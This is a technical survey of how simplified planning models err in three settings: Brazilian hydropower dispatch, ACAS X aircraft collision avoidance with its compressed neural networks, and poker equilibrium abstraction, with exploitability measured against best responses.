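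In reality, electricity splits among all available paths in proportions set by Kirchhoff's voltage law. On this grid, 80 percent of the cheap plant's output takes the direct line, so the plant alone fills that line when it produces 81 MW. The hydro plant also sends 40 percent of its output over the line. Keeping the expensive plant off therefore requires at least 37.5 MW of hydro.

An optimistic plan drains the reservoir because it undervalues water. Between 10 and 37.5 MW, the plan assumes that each extra megawatt-hour of hydropower saves only 20 reais of cheap fuel. In operation it saves 60 reais, because half of it replaces power from the expensive plant, which costs 100 reais per megawatt-hour. The operator therefore releases too much water in ordinary months and has too little left in dry ones. The expensive plant then has to run, and the market price jumps because the most expensive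 plant in use normally sets it.

Brigatto and colleagues also tested a plan that ignored the n−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep supplying customers after the loss of any one component. On a similar triangle, where the rule covered only transmission lines, the gap was about ten times as large. They report that in 2012 Brazil's operators regularly applied a stricter n−2 rule, and n−3 during storms. Brigatto's dissertation suggests that such mismatches may have contributed to unplanned falls in Brazil's reservoir levels, but doesn't establish this.

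### Five grid models tested under alternating current

The 2016 study used a linear approximation of the grid as its detailed model. *Assessing the Cost of Network Simplifications in Long-Term Hydrothermal Dispatch Planning Models* (Rosemberg, Street and colleagues, 2021) used the full alternating-current equations instead, and compared five planning models. The transport model is the freight model described above. The direct-current model adds a linear version of Kirchhoff's voltage law but ignores the power lost in the lines, and a third model includes those losses.

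The other two models are the second-order cone and semidefinite relaxations. A relaxation drops the non-convex part of the equations. It allows everything the real grid allows, plus some physically impossible flows, so its cost estimates can be too low but never too high. The semidefinite relaxation is the tightest of those tested, meaning it allows the fewest impossible flows.

For each planning model, Rosemberg and colleagues ran SDDP until it converged. They then ran more rounds in which the forward pass used the alternating-current equations and the backward pass kept the planning model. This added cuts at the storage levels that real operation would reach, so that missing cuts would not distort the comparison. Finally, they simulated operation in 3,000 new inflow scenarios.

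They did this for the three-bus triangle and for a 28-bus system based on Bolivian data. The table shows costs in millions of dollars and the time taken to run SDDP.

| Planning model | Three buses: predicted cost | Actual cost | Gap | Minutes | Bolivia: gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 43.2 | 54.7 | 11.5 | 5 | 17.1% | 5 |
| Direct current | 43.4 | 48.9 | 5.5 | 5 | 9.9% | 5 |
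| Direct current with losses | 45.4 | 48.1 | 2.7 | 16 | −0.6% | 54 |
| Second-order cone | 45.0 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 24 | 0.19% | 119 |
| Semidefinite | 45.5 | 48.3 | 2.8 | 47 | – | Stopped after four weeks |

These are prediction gaps caused by the simplified grid, since the planning and operating models were otherwise the same. The number of states matters only indirectly. There were too many for planners to keep using a table, and the method that replaced it requires a convex model. A planner that learns its model from data can have a similar gap for a different reason.

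The exact optimality gaps are unknown, because nobody can compute the best policy under the full equations. But another policy cost 48.1 million on the triangle, 6.7 million less than the transport policy, so the transport policy's optimality gap is at least 6.7 million. Costs that the plan left out and no policy could have avoided account for at most 4.8 million of its 11.5 million prediction gap.

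The second-order cone plan had a more realistic cost forecast than the direct-current plan, but it cost 6 million more in operation. Its forecast was 45.0 million, which is closer to what any of the policies achieved than the direct-current plan's 43.4 million. The direct-current model leaves out losses, which lowers its forecast, but it includes the voltage law, so its water values are roughly right. The second-order cone relaxation represents the voltage law poorly on a grid with loops. As in Tetris, the decision depends on differences in value, here the slope of the future cost function, so an error in the overall level does less harm.

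On the triangle, the transport and second-order cone policies both drained the reservoir to very low levels. The operator then had to cut off some customers, and average prices rose sharply. On the Bolivian grid, which has only three loops, the second-order cone policy did about as well as the best policy. The same simplification can therefore do much more harm on one grid than on another.

The semidefinite model, the tightest relaxation, was not the best model in either case. On the triangle, its policy cost 0.4 percent more than the policy from the direct-current model with losses. Even a tight relaxation errs on the side of optimism, so it tends to undervalue water. The model with losses can err in either direction. It stored more water than the semidefinite model on the triangle, and it slightly overestimated the cost in Bolivia. The semidefinite model also took too long to solve for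 the Bolivian system, because SDDP has to solve the grid equations millions of times.

Switching from the transport model to the direct-current model roughly halved the gap in both systems and added almost no computing time, so computing time doesn't explain why planners would choose the transport model on grids of this size. Rosemberg and colleagues note that Chile's planners used the direct-current model with losses while Brazil's used the transport model, and recommend that operators test the Chilean approach on their own systems.

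### Brazil's official models in 2026

Brazil's official software for computing water values still has no explicit grid constraints, according to *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, 2026). In recent years the official runs have stopped after 30 to 50 rounds of SDDP. They use Pereira and Pinto's original stopping test, which checks whether the lower bound is within the margin of error of the upper bound and can end a run too early.

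The 2026 study focuses on another simplification, the inflow forecast. SDDP requires convexity, so it cannot directly use nonlinear forecasting models. Brazil therefore uses a linear model whose forecasts return to the long-term average. During a long drought, such forecasts are too high month after month. Official forecasts have shown a statistically significant optimistic bias for more than a decade.

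The operating record fits this explanation. Between January 2014 and October 2026, reservoirs were mostly lower than planned, and some six-month forecasts of stored energy were too high by about a third of the country's total storage capacity. Operators often responded by running thermal plants that the official model had not scheduled, including in 48 of the 61 months in which reservoirs were at most 40 percent full. In the 2021 drought, this added more than $3.8 billion to consumers' costs. The record cannot show how much of this came from the forecasts, because the weather, the missing grid constraints and the operators' own decisions also contributed.

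To isolate the effect of the forecasts, Brigatto and colleagues trained one policy on the official inflow model and another on a version corrected for the bias. They tested both on the same 2,000 inflow scenarios. Over five years, the policy trained on the official model cost an average of 208 billion reais, compared with 29 billion for the one trained on the corrected model. Customers lost power in 10.3 percent of scenarios under the first policy and 0.9 percent under the second.

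The real difference is probably smaller, partly because the test scenarios came from the corrected inflow model, which favours the policy trained on it. Both policies also minimised average cost, whereas Brazil's operator has made the official model more risk-averse to compensate for the discrepancies. The operator recalibrates the level of risk aversion every year, using what Brigatto and colleagues call ad hoc procedures. The other main change is a March 2024 resolution by the National Energy Policy Council, aimed at making data and models more consistent across the sector.

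The study calculates the revenue of a hypothetical hydropower producer that wants to limit its losses in bad quarters. After adjusting for risk, the producer earns 9.1 million reais with the official forecasts and 8.2 million with the corrected ones, so it would have no financial reason to support a correction. The study gives no evidence that any real company has profited from the bias.

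## Aircraft collision avoidance: a planning table compressed into neural networks

An encounter between two aircraft has far fewer variables than a system of 39 reservoirs, so designers can compute a full table of what to do in each situation. The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that relies on such tables. An early version for unmanned aircraft needed a table too large for aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. In simulations, the networks had about the same collision rate as the table. Other researchers later found encounters in which such networks steered one aircraft into the path of another.

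### How the table is made

ACAS X is the planned successor to the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger aircraft must carry. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also give instructions to turn. Both are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

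Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early vertical version of the system from its published description. The state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two climb rates, the previous advisory and whether the pilot is following it. A countdown of up to 40 seconds gives the time until the aircraft reach the same point on the map. In the model, the climb rate of the other aircraft, called the intruder, changes at random each second. After an ordinary advisory to climb or descend, a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to comply.

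Backward recursion starts at zero seconds, where a near collision incurs a large penalty. For t seconds earlier, the expected cost of advisory a in state s is

T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + average over next states s′ of min over a′ of T_(t−1)(s′, a′).

The term c(s, a) includes smaller penalties for actions that disturb the pilot, such as issuing an alert or reversing an earlier one, and a reward for ending an alert. The formula is the Bellman equation with costs instead of rewards. The table has 4.8 million states with 21 grid values for each of the three continuous variables, and 536 million with 101 values each.

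The horizontal table for ACAS Xu is larger because turning involves more geometry. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list its seven variables:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
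- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. In flight, it looks up the grid point nearest to the measured state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

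Dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The designers removed grid points where the scores varied smoothly, which shrank the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million points. With five scores per point, it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues estimated that older ones could hold a version smaller than 120 megabytes.

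### Compressing the table into 45 networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single neural network to predict the five scores from the seven variables by minimising the squared error of the scores. As in Tetris, small errors often changed which advisory ranked highest, and the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. They then increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other's, which raised agreement to between 90 and 94 percent.

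This network took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, and chose a different advisory from the table at 2 percent of grid points. But it was 50 times slower than looking up an advisory in the table. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time, so the system became slightly faster than the table, and the 45 networks together took up about as much space as the single network.

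They compared the table with successive versions of the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise.

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the scores | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| After also training on the scores as adjusted in flight | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

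The jump came from a penalty for declaring the aircraft clear of conflict while it was still on course to pass close to the intruder. A neural network tends to smooth out such jumps, so Julian and colleagues left the penalty out of the training data and added it to the network's output afterwards.

In simulations, the first networks had about 25 percent more near collisions than the table. The final networks did about as well as the table, with a difference small enough to be chance. But Julian and colleagues noted that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

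### Searching backward from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for failures in a closely related set of 45 networks, which were a research prototype, not the certified product. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These conditions are easier than real flight, and sensor error or a slow pilot cannot explain a failure that occurs under them.

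Their method is a form of backward recursion:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into 1,267,200 small groups, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the last advisory, and whether their vertical separation is changing.
2. For each group, calculate exactly which states one second earlier would have led to it under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, with the inputs rounded to a grid, and keep only the states in which the networks would really have given that advisory.
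4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves that the group cannot be reached, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is inactive.

If the search reaches that distance, it has found a complete path from an ordinary starting position to a near collision. Because the path might exist only in the rounded version, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks. They made the grid finer and searched again if the aircraft stayed apart in the replay. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real failure in the original one.

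It usually found a real failure within a minute. In the most worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind another aircraft, which is flying at 114 feet per second and already moving away from the intruder's path. The starting positions imply that the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight. Instead, the system orders a series of right turns that take the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later they are 253 feet apart.

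In another case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that the system needs a longer range because the aircraft is slow, at 140 feet per second. But range cannot be the whole explanation, because given the geometry of the encounter, a strong left turn through 90 degrees would have kept the two aircraft about a mile apart.

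Random testing would rarely have found these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, choosing the starting states uniformly at random. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, batches averaged 17.07 unsafe encounters, or one in 88,000. When their altitude separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or one in 21 million. Random testing also missed the more extreme combinations of speeds. In the unsafe level-flight cases it found, the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found an unsafe case at 882 feet per second.

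The policy the networks executed differed from the one their designers assumed. The designers expected the networks to follow the table's advice closely enough to keep aircraft apart. The average collision rate supported that assumption, but an average can stay the same while a system prevents some collisions and causes others. A targeted search can find these rare failures much faster than ordinary testing, as trained opponents have done with Go programs.

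Bak and Tran did prove that, with inputs rounded to 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the networks avoided every near collision as long as the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and checked the aircraft's positions once per second. At 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again. The safe range is of little practical use because it starts at about 592 knots, and the ACAS X standards assume a maximum ground speed of 600 knots.

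### Where the failures come from

A failure can come from the compression, from the assumptions behind the table, or from the grid. The compression is the likely cause in one of Bak and Tran's cases, where the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction changes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean that the intruder is directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

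The cause of the tail chase is less clear. Bak and Tran do not report running the same encounters on the original table, so the table might have given the same bad advice.

Tables can fail even without compression. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined a version of the airliner system that uses no neural networks. They worked out mathematically where an intruder could be without causing a near collision if the pilot followed a given advisory and both aircraft otherwise flew straight. They then compared these safe regions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid points. At 2.3 percent of them, or about 15 billion, the advice was potentially unsafe and a safer advisory was available. This calculation allowed the pilot three seconds to respond, and the figure was 2.4 percent with an immediate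 response.

These percentages do not measure how often the system would fail in flight. Many of the grid points represent unusual situations. The analysis also assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct itself a second later. It also left out adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

In one of the failures, the equipped aircraft is climbing towards a descending intruder, and the two would have passed safely. The table's instruction to the pilot not to climb leads to a near collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues report that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving it.

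This error probably came from how the designers avoided the curse of dimensionality. Instead of storing 648.6 billion points, they used two smaller tables, one with 698,819 points and one with 38 million. Judging by the grid's dimensions, the first table converts the horizontal geometry into the time left before the aircraft meet, and the second scores the advisories for that time. Splitting the table saves a lot of memory, but any error in the timing affects the choice of advisory.

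The grid also introduces errors. The airliner system estimates scores between grid points by averaging the scores at the surrounding points. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between the points, A and B each score 5, so the system chooses C, which was not the best advisory at either point. Jeannin and colleagues point out that checking every grid point therefore doesn't show which advisory the system will choose between them.

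Von Essen and Giannakopoulou tested how much a finer grid helps. With the original penalties, the finer grid produced more near collisions, although the new policy scored better overall by issuing fewer alerts. After they chose new penalties and tripled the resolution for height, near collisions fell from about 2.5 to 2.1 per 10,000 simulated encounters. An even finer height grid brought no further improvement.

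Late pilot responses mattered far more in that early vertical system. From the most dangerous starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.92 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, the highest probability from any starting state was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. But late responses cannot explain the failures Bak and Tran found, because their analysis assumed that pilots respond immediately.

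### Making the networks safer

As one remedy, Bak and Tran propose rounding the inputs in flight the same way as in the proof, so that the networks behave like a large lookup table and the system that flies is exactly the one that was analysed. The method works for networks of any size and usually reduces performance only slightly. But rounding makes a system easier to check, not necessarily safe, and their rounded networks still failed at most speeds.

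Another is to switch to a backup system in situations where nobody has proved the networks safe. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) worked forward from the moment an aircraft first detects an intruder 8,000 feet away. They fixed the speeds at 700 feet per second for the aircraft and 600 for the intruder, and kept both at the same altitude. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the 45-network controller safe for 90.3 percent of starting states. The other 9.7 percent may also be safe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft could go. Their proposed monitor would hand control to a backup system in those states, which would help only if the backup is more robust than the networks.

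Jeannin and colleagues suggest a similar check for the table. The system could compare each advisory with the safe regions before issuing it and replace any that failed. Designers could also build the safe regions into the original optimisation, or add a penalty for unsafe advisories in flight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends this kind of analysis to intruders whose pilots make their own decisions.

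Safety nets correct errors introduced by the compression. Developers run the network at every grid point, compare its advice with the original table's, and store the table's advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two safety nets for simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. The horizontal networks matched the table at 99.65 percent of grid points, and the complete system took up 4.76 mebibytes (MiB). The vertical networks matched at 97.77 percent, and their system took up 223 MiB, 99.4 percent of it for the list of exceptions. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce this to about 20 MiB.

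The system is guaranteed to match the table at every grid point. In flight, it rounds the measured state to the nearest point, and the guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. The system also reproduces any mistakes in the table. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which excludes the large speed differences in the failures Bak and Tran found. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in theirs, so the list of exceptions could grow considerably.

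A network also does not have to match the table every time to be safe. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained the vertical networks of an earlier version of the same open-source system. These networks gave the table's advisory only 94.9 percent of the time, but Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the networks would avoid every near collision with a level-flying intruder if the pilot's accelerations stayed within set limits.

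The proof failed when the pilot was allowed three seconds to respond. The system could then keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. A rule against repeated reversals fixed this. The horizontal networks could not be proven safe when the intruder was as fast as the equipped aircraft.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near collision from each starting region. This separates very unlikely failures from common ones, which a check of whether a near collision is possible can't do. The method divides the possible states into cells and assumes the worst action that the network could take anywhere in each cell. Smaller cells give a tighter limit but take more computation, so the method uses them mainly where the network's advice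 changes.

### Certification

RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, published performance standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020. According to Christensen and colleagues, however, the new system cannot run on current aircraft computers. They say it needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes.

Certifying a neural network would remove much of the memory problem, but regulators must decide what evidence to accept. In its published guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show how a network will behave throughout its intended operating conditions, including rare ones. A newer draft, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote their paper. They argue that safety nets would meet several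 of EASA's requirements because developers can check every grid point, but they present their own system as a demonstration on a reduced problem. No regulator appears to have certified a neural-network version of ACAS X.

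## Poker and Stratego: simplified games, hidden information and measured exploitability

The collision-avoidance tables assume that the other aircraft moves at random. In poker and Stratego, the other player is trying to win and knows things the planner does not. Much of what researchers know about exploitability, which is how much a policy loses to an opponent who knows it and plays the best response, comes from poker. They can compute it exactly for the smallest version of poker that people play competitively, and they have lower bounds for larger versions.

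### Why a position has no value of its own

A chess endgame table can give each position a single value because that value depends only on what can happen next. In a game with hidden information, a position's value also depends on how the players behaved earlier.

Kuhn poker is small enough to show this. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can check or bet one chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call, by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

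Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the second player bets. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding loses 1. If the second player bets only with the king, the first player should fold, and the position is worth −1. If the second player bets with the jack as well, the first player sees the same card and the same actions, but calling now breaks even on average and the position is worth 0.

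Backward recursion therefore fails, because the values of later positions depend on earlier choices that it has not yet computed. Bowling, Burch and colleagues point out in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017) that "strongly solved" is not well defined for such games, because positions after the start have no unique value.

Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 3 × 10^17 states, fewer than checkers. Yet no program won a meaningful match against poker professionals until 17 years after the checkers program Chinook first won a game against the world champion.

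### Equilibrium and best response

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always checks. If the second player bets, the first player calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen a third of the time. After a check, the second player bets with the king, checks with the queen, and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. If the first player bets instead, the second player calls or folds each card with the same probabilities as the first player would.

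The bluffing rate makes calling and folding equally good for a first player with the queen. If the second player bluffs with a fraction p of jacks, calling earns

(2p − 2) / (1 + p)

on average. This equals the −1 from folding when p = 1/3. Under these policies the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand.

Now suppose the second player never bluffs but otherwise follows the equilibrium policy. The table gives the first player's best response and its average result in chips.

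| First player's card | Best response | Result | Result in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check, fold to a bet | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Check, fold to a bet | 0 | −1/3 |
| King | Bet | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| Average | | 1/18 | −1/18 |

The second player now loses 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of winning 1/18, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 1/9 of a chip per hand. But a second player who never bluffs still wins 1/18 against a first player who keeps to the equilibrium policy, so a match between them would not reveal the weakness.

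Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). The big blind is the larger of two forced bets at the start of a hand, and the small blind is half as large. A player who folds every hand loses the big blind and the small blind alternately, an average of 750 mbb/h. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives a rule of thumb that a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/h. For games without blinds, researchers use thousandths of the smaller bet, which equals the big blind in limit hold'em. Never bluffing in Kuhn poker costs 111 thousandths of a bet per hand.

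### Solving a smaller game

Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, counting situations as the same if the player cannot tell them apart. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10^160. For years the leading programs dealt with this by abstraction:

1. Put hands of similar strength and potential into groups, and allow only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all remaining chips.
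2. Find an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game.
3. During play, look up the group that contains the real hand, and treat each real bet as the most similar one in the smaller game.

The first step forces the program to play every hand in a group alike, so a poor grouping makes the policy more exploitable, as *Abstraction Agent* (2026) notes. The third step causes translation errors, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as unavoidable because the smaller game has fewer states. For example, if the smaller game includes bets of 100 and 400 chips but not 180, the program may respond to a bet of 180 as if it were 100, and use the wrong pot size from then on.

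For the second step, most programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007. The program repeatedly plays against itself and, for each action at each decision point, tracks the total extra amount it would have earned by always taking that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals, so if calling has a total of 30 and folding 10, it calls three quarters of the time in the next round. The current policy can keep shifting, but the average policy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Memory grows only in proportion to the number of decision points, which made much larger games solvable.

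### When a finer simplification is worse

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested programmers' assumption that a larger, more detailed abstraction would give a stronger policy. They used Leduc hold'em, which has two jacks, two queens, two kings and two rounds of betting, because it is small enough to compute exploitability exactly. They simplified each player's view of the cards separately and measured how exploitable the first player's policy was in the full game, in thousandths of the smaller bet.

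| First player's view | Opponent's view | First player's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0 |
| Jacks and queens merged | Full | 69.0 |
| Jacks and queens merged | Jacks and queens merged | 272.2 |
| Full | Jacks and queens merged | 348.9 |

When the opponent's view was simplified, giving the first player a full view made the policy more exploitable, probably because the solution was tuned to the opponent in the smaller game. A first player with a full view can profit from an opponent who can't tell jacks from queens, but doing so may leave openings for a real opponent who can. Waugh and colleagues found similar failures when they restricted the players' bets instead of merging cards.

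They also proved that adding detail to one player's view cannot make that player's worst case worse if the opponent's view is left unsimplified. Solving the game then finds the policy with the best worst case among those available, and added detail only widens the choice. In large games, however, leaving even one player's view unsimplified usually takes too much computation.

### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

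Johanson and colleagues made it possible to measure the exploitability of real competition programs. An ordinary best-response calculation visits every state, which in limit hold'em would take ten years at three billion states per second. They organised the calculation around the shared cards and the bets, which both players can see. The opponent cannot see which of the 1,326 possible hands the best responder holds, so the program can look up the opponent's probabilities once and use them for every hand. Together with faster hand comparisons, treating equivalent suits alike, and using 72 processors, this reduced the time to just over a day.

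Head-to-head results were a poor guide to exploitability among the seven programs tested from the 2010 competition, which were exploitable for between 135 and 422 mbb/h. Rockhopper, the top-ranked of the seven, was exploitable for 300 mbb/h. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/h but was exploitable for 399, while the least exploitable program lost to Rockhopper by 3.

The failures from Leduc hold'em did not appear to be common here. For each of four abstraction methods, adding detail consistently reduced exploitability, with diminishing returns. But running CFR for longer could make a policy worse in the full game even as it kept improving in the smaller one. Its exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

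Adding 7 percent to the winner's payoff made the smaller game less accurate, but it reduced the resulting strategy's exploitability in the real game from 267 to 261 mbb/h. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may mask some of the errors from abstraction.

### Limit hold'em without abstraction

In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em. Its only abstraction was to treat equivalent suits alike, which loses nothing and still left 1.38 × 10^13 decision points. Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant of CFR and compressed the data from 262 terabytes to under 11. The computation took more than 900 processor-years on 4,800 cores.

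Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably distinguish the computed policy from a perfect one. Someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 mbb per hand. A policy exploitable for less than 1 mbb per hand would therefore still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing ahead of the opponent best able to exploit it. Bowling and colleagues used an exact best-response calculation to confirm that Cepheus met this standard.

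### A simple opponent for no-limit programs

No-limit hold'em is too large to compute an exact best response. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) therefore built a simple opponent called local best response. It uses the policy of the poker program it plays against to calculate how likely the program is to hold each hand. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by how often the policy takes that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

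It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that the program will either fold immediately or go on to the end of the hand with no further betting. If the pot is P and there is no bet to match, a bet of size a is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × [ w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a ],

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the chance of winning if it does not. With P = 100, a = 100, f = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. Checking with a 60 percent chance of winning would be worth 60, so it bets.

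The method's average winnings, which the table gives in mbb/h, are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. With the larger sets of bets, the method won more when it only checked and called in the first two of the four betting rounds, so those columns show results for that approach.

| Program | Fold and call only | With pot-sized and all-in bets | With 56 betting options |
|---|---|---|---|
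| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program with no card abstraction | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Lisý and Bowling found that every competition program they tested could be exploited for more than 3,180 mbb/h, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Two of these programs, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 24 mbb/h separated the top three in matches against each other. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, although Act1 was less exploitable by this measure. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner because its developers could not support the evaluation before the deadline.

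Merging hands caused most of the losses. The programs' own smaller games almost always include the bets in the middle column, so translation has little effect on those results. The program in the last row distinguishes every hand but plans for only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost to it when limited to those sizes, but won 2,403 mbb/h when using other sizes. An exact best response limited to the planned sizes would still have won 90 mbb/h, so beating local best response does not prove that a program is hard to exploit.

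The no-limit programs were more exploitable than Cepheus, which could lose less than 1 mbb/h, partly because larger sums are at stake in no-limit poker. When each player has 200 big blinds, a player who calls every bet can lose 50,000 mbb/h. But a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h in both limit and no-limit poker, and only the no-limit programs could lose more than that.

### Solving again during play

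A program can reduce both kinds of error by solving the rest of the hand again once it knows the shared cards and the bets so far. The remaining game is smaller, so it needs less abstraction. But solving it in isolation can produce an exploitable policy.

In Kuhn poker, the first player may hold the queen and face a bet. If the second player bluffs a third of the time with the jack, calling and folding both lose one chip on average. Always folding is therefore a correct solution to the rest of the hand, but an opponent who knew the first player would do this would bluff every time they held the jack.

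To avoid this, the program can record what each possible opposing hand was worth to the opponent under the original plan, then look for a policy that raises none of those values. Let q be the probability that the first player calls with the queen. For the second player, betting is worth −1/2 − 3q/2 with the jack and 1 + q/2 with the king. The equilibrium values are −1 and 7/6. To keep either value from rising, q must be at least 1/3 for the jack and at most 1/3 for the king, so the program recovers the equilibrium policy.

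*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to no-limit hold'em. At each decision, DeepStack solves the game again, looking a limited number of moves ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of every possible hand beyond that point. It includes the opponent's actual bet in the calculation, so it does not have to translate the bet. DeepStack beat professional players, and local best response lost money against it. Earlier programs did much worse against local best response, but DeepStack's result sets no upper limit on its exploitability.

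Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, repeatedly computed a more detailed policy for the rest of the hand. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* later greatly reduced the computing resources such methods need. Where the search stops, the opponent can choose among several policies for the remainder of the hand, so the plan must work against each of them. The resulting program ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier leading programs.

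### Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it battles an enemy piece. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, so the two players together have more than 10^66 possible arrangements. DeepStack keeps a value for each of 1,326 possible poker hands, which no computer could do for 10^33 arrangements.

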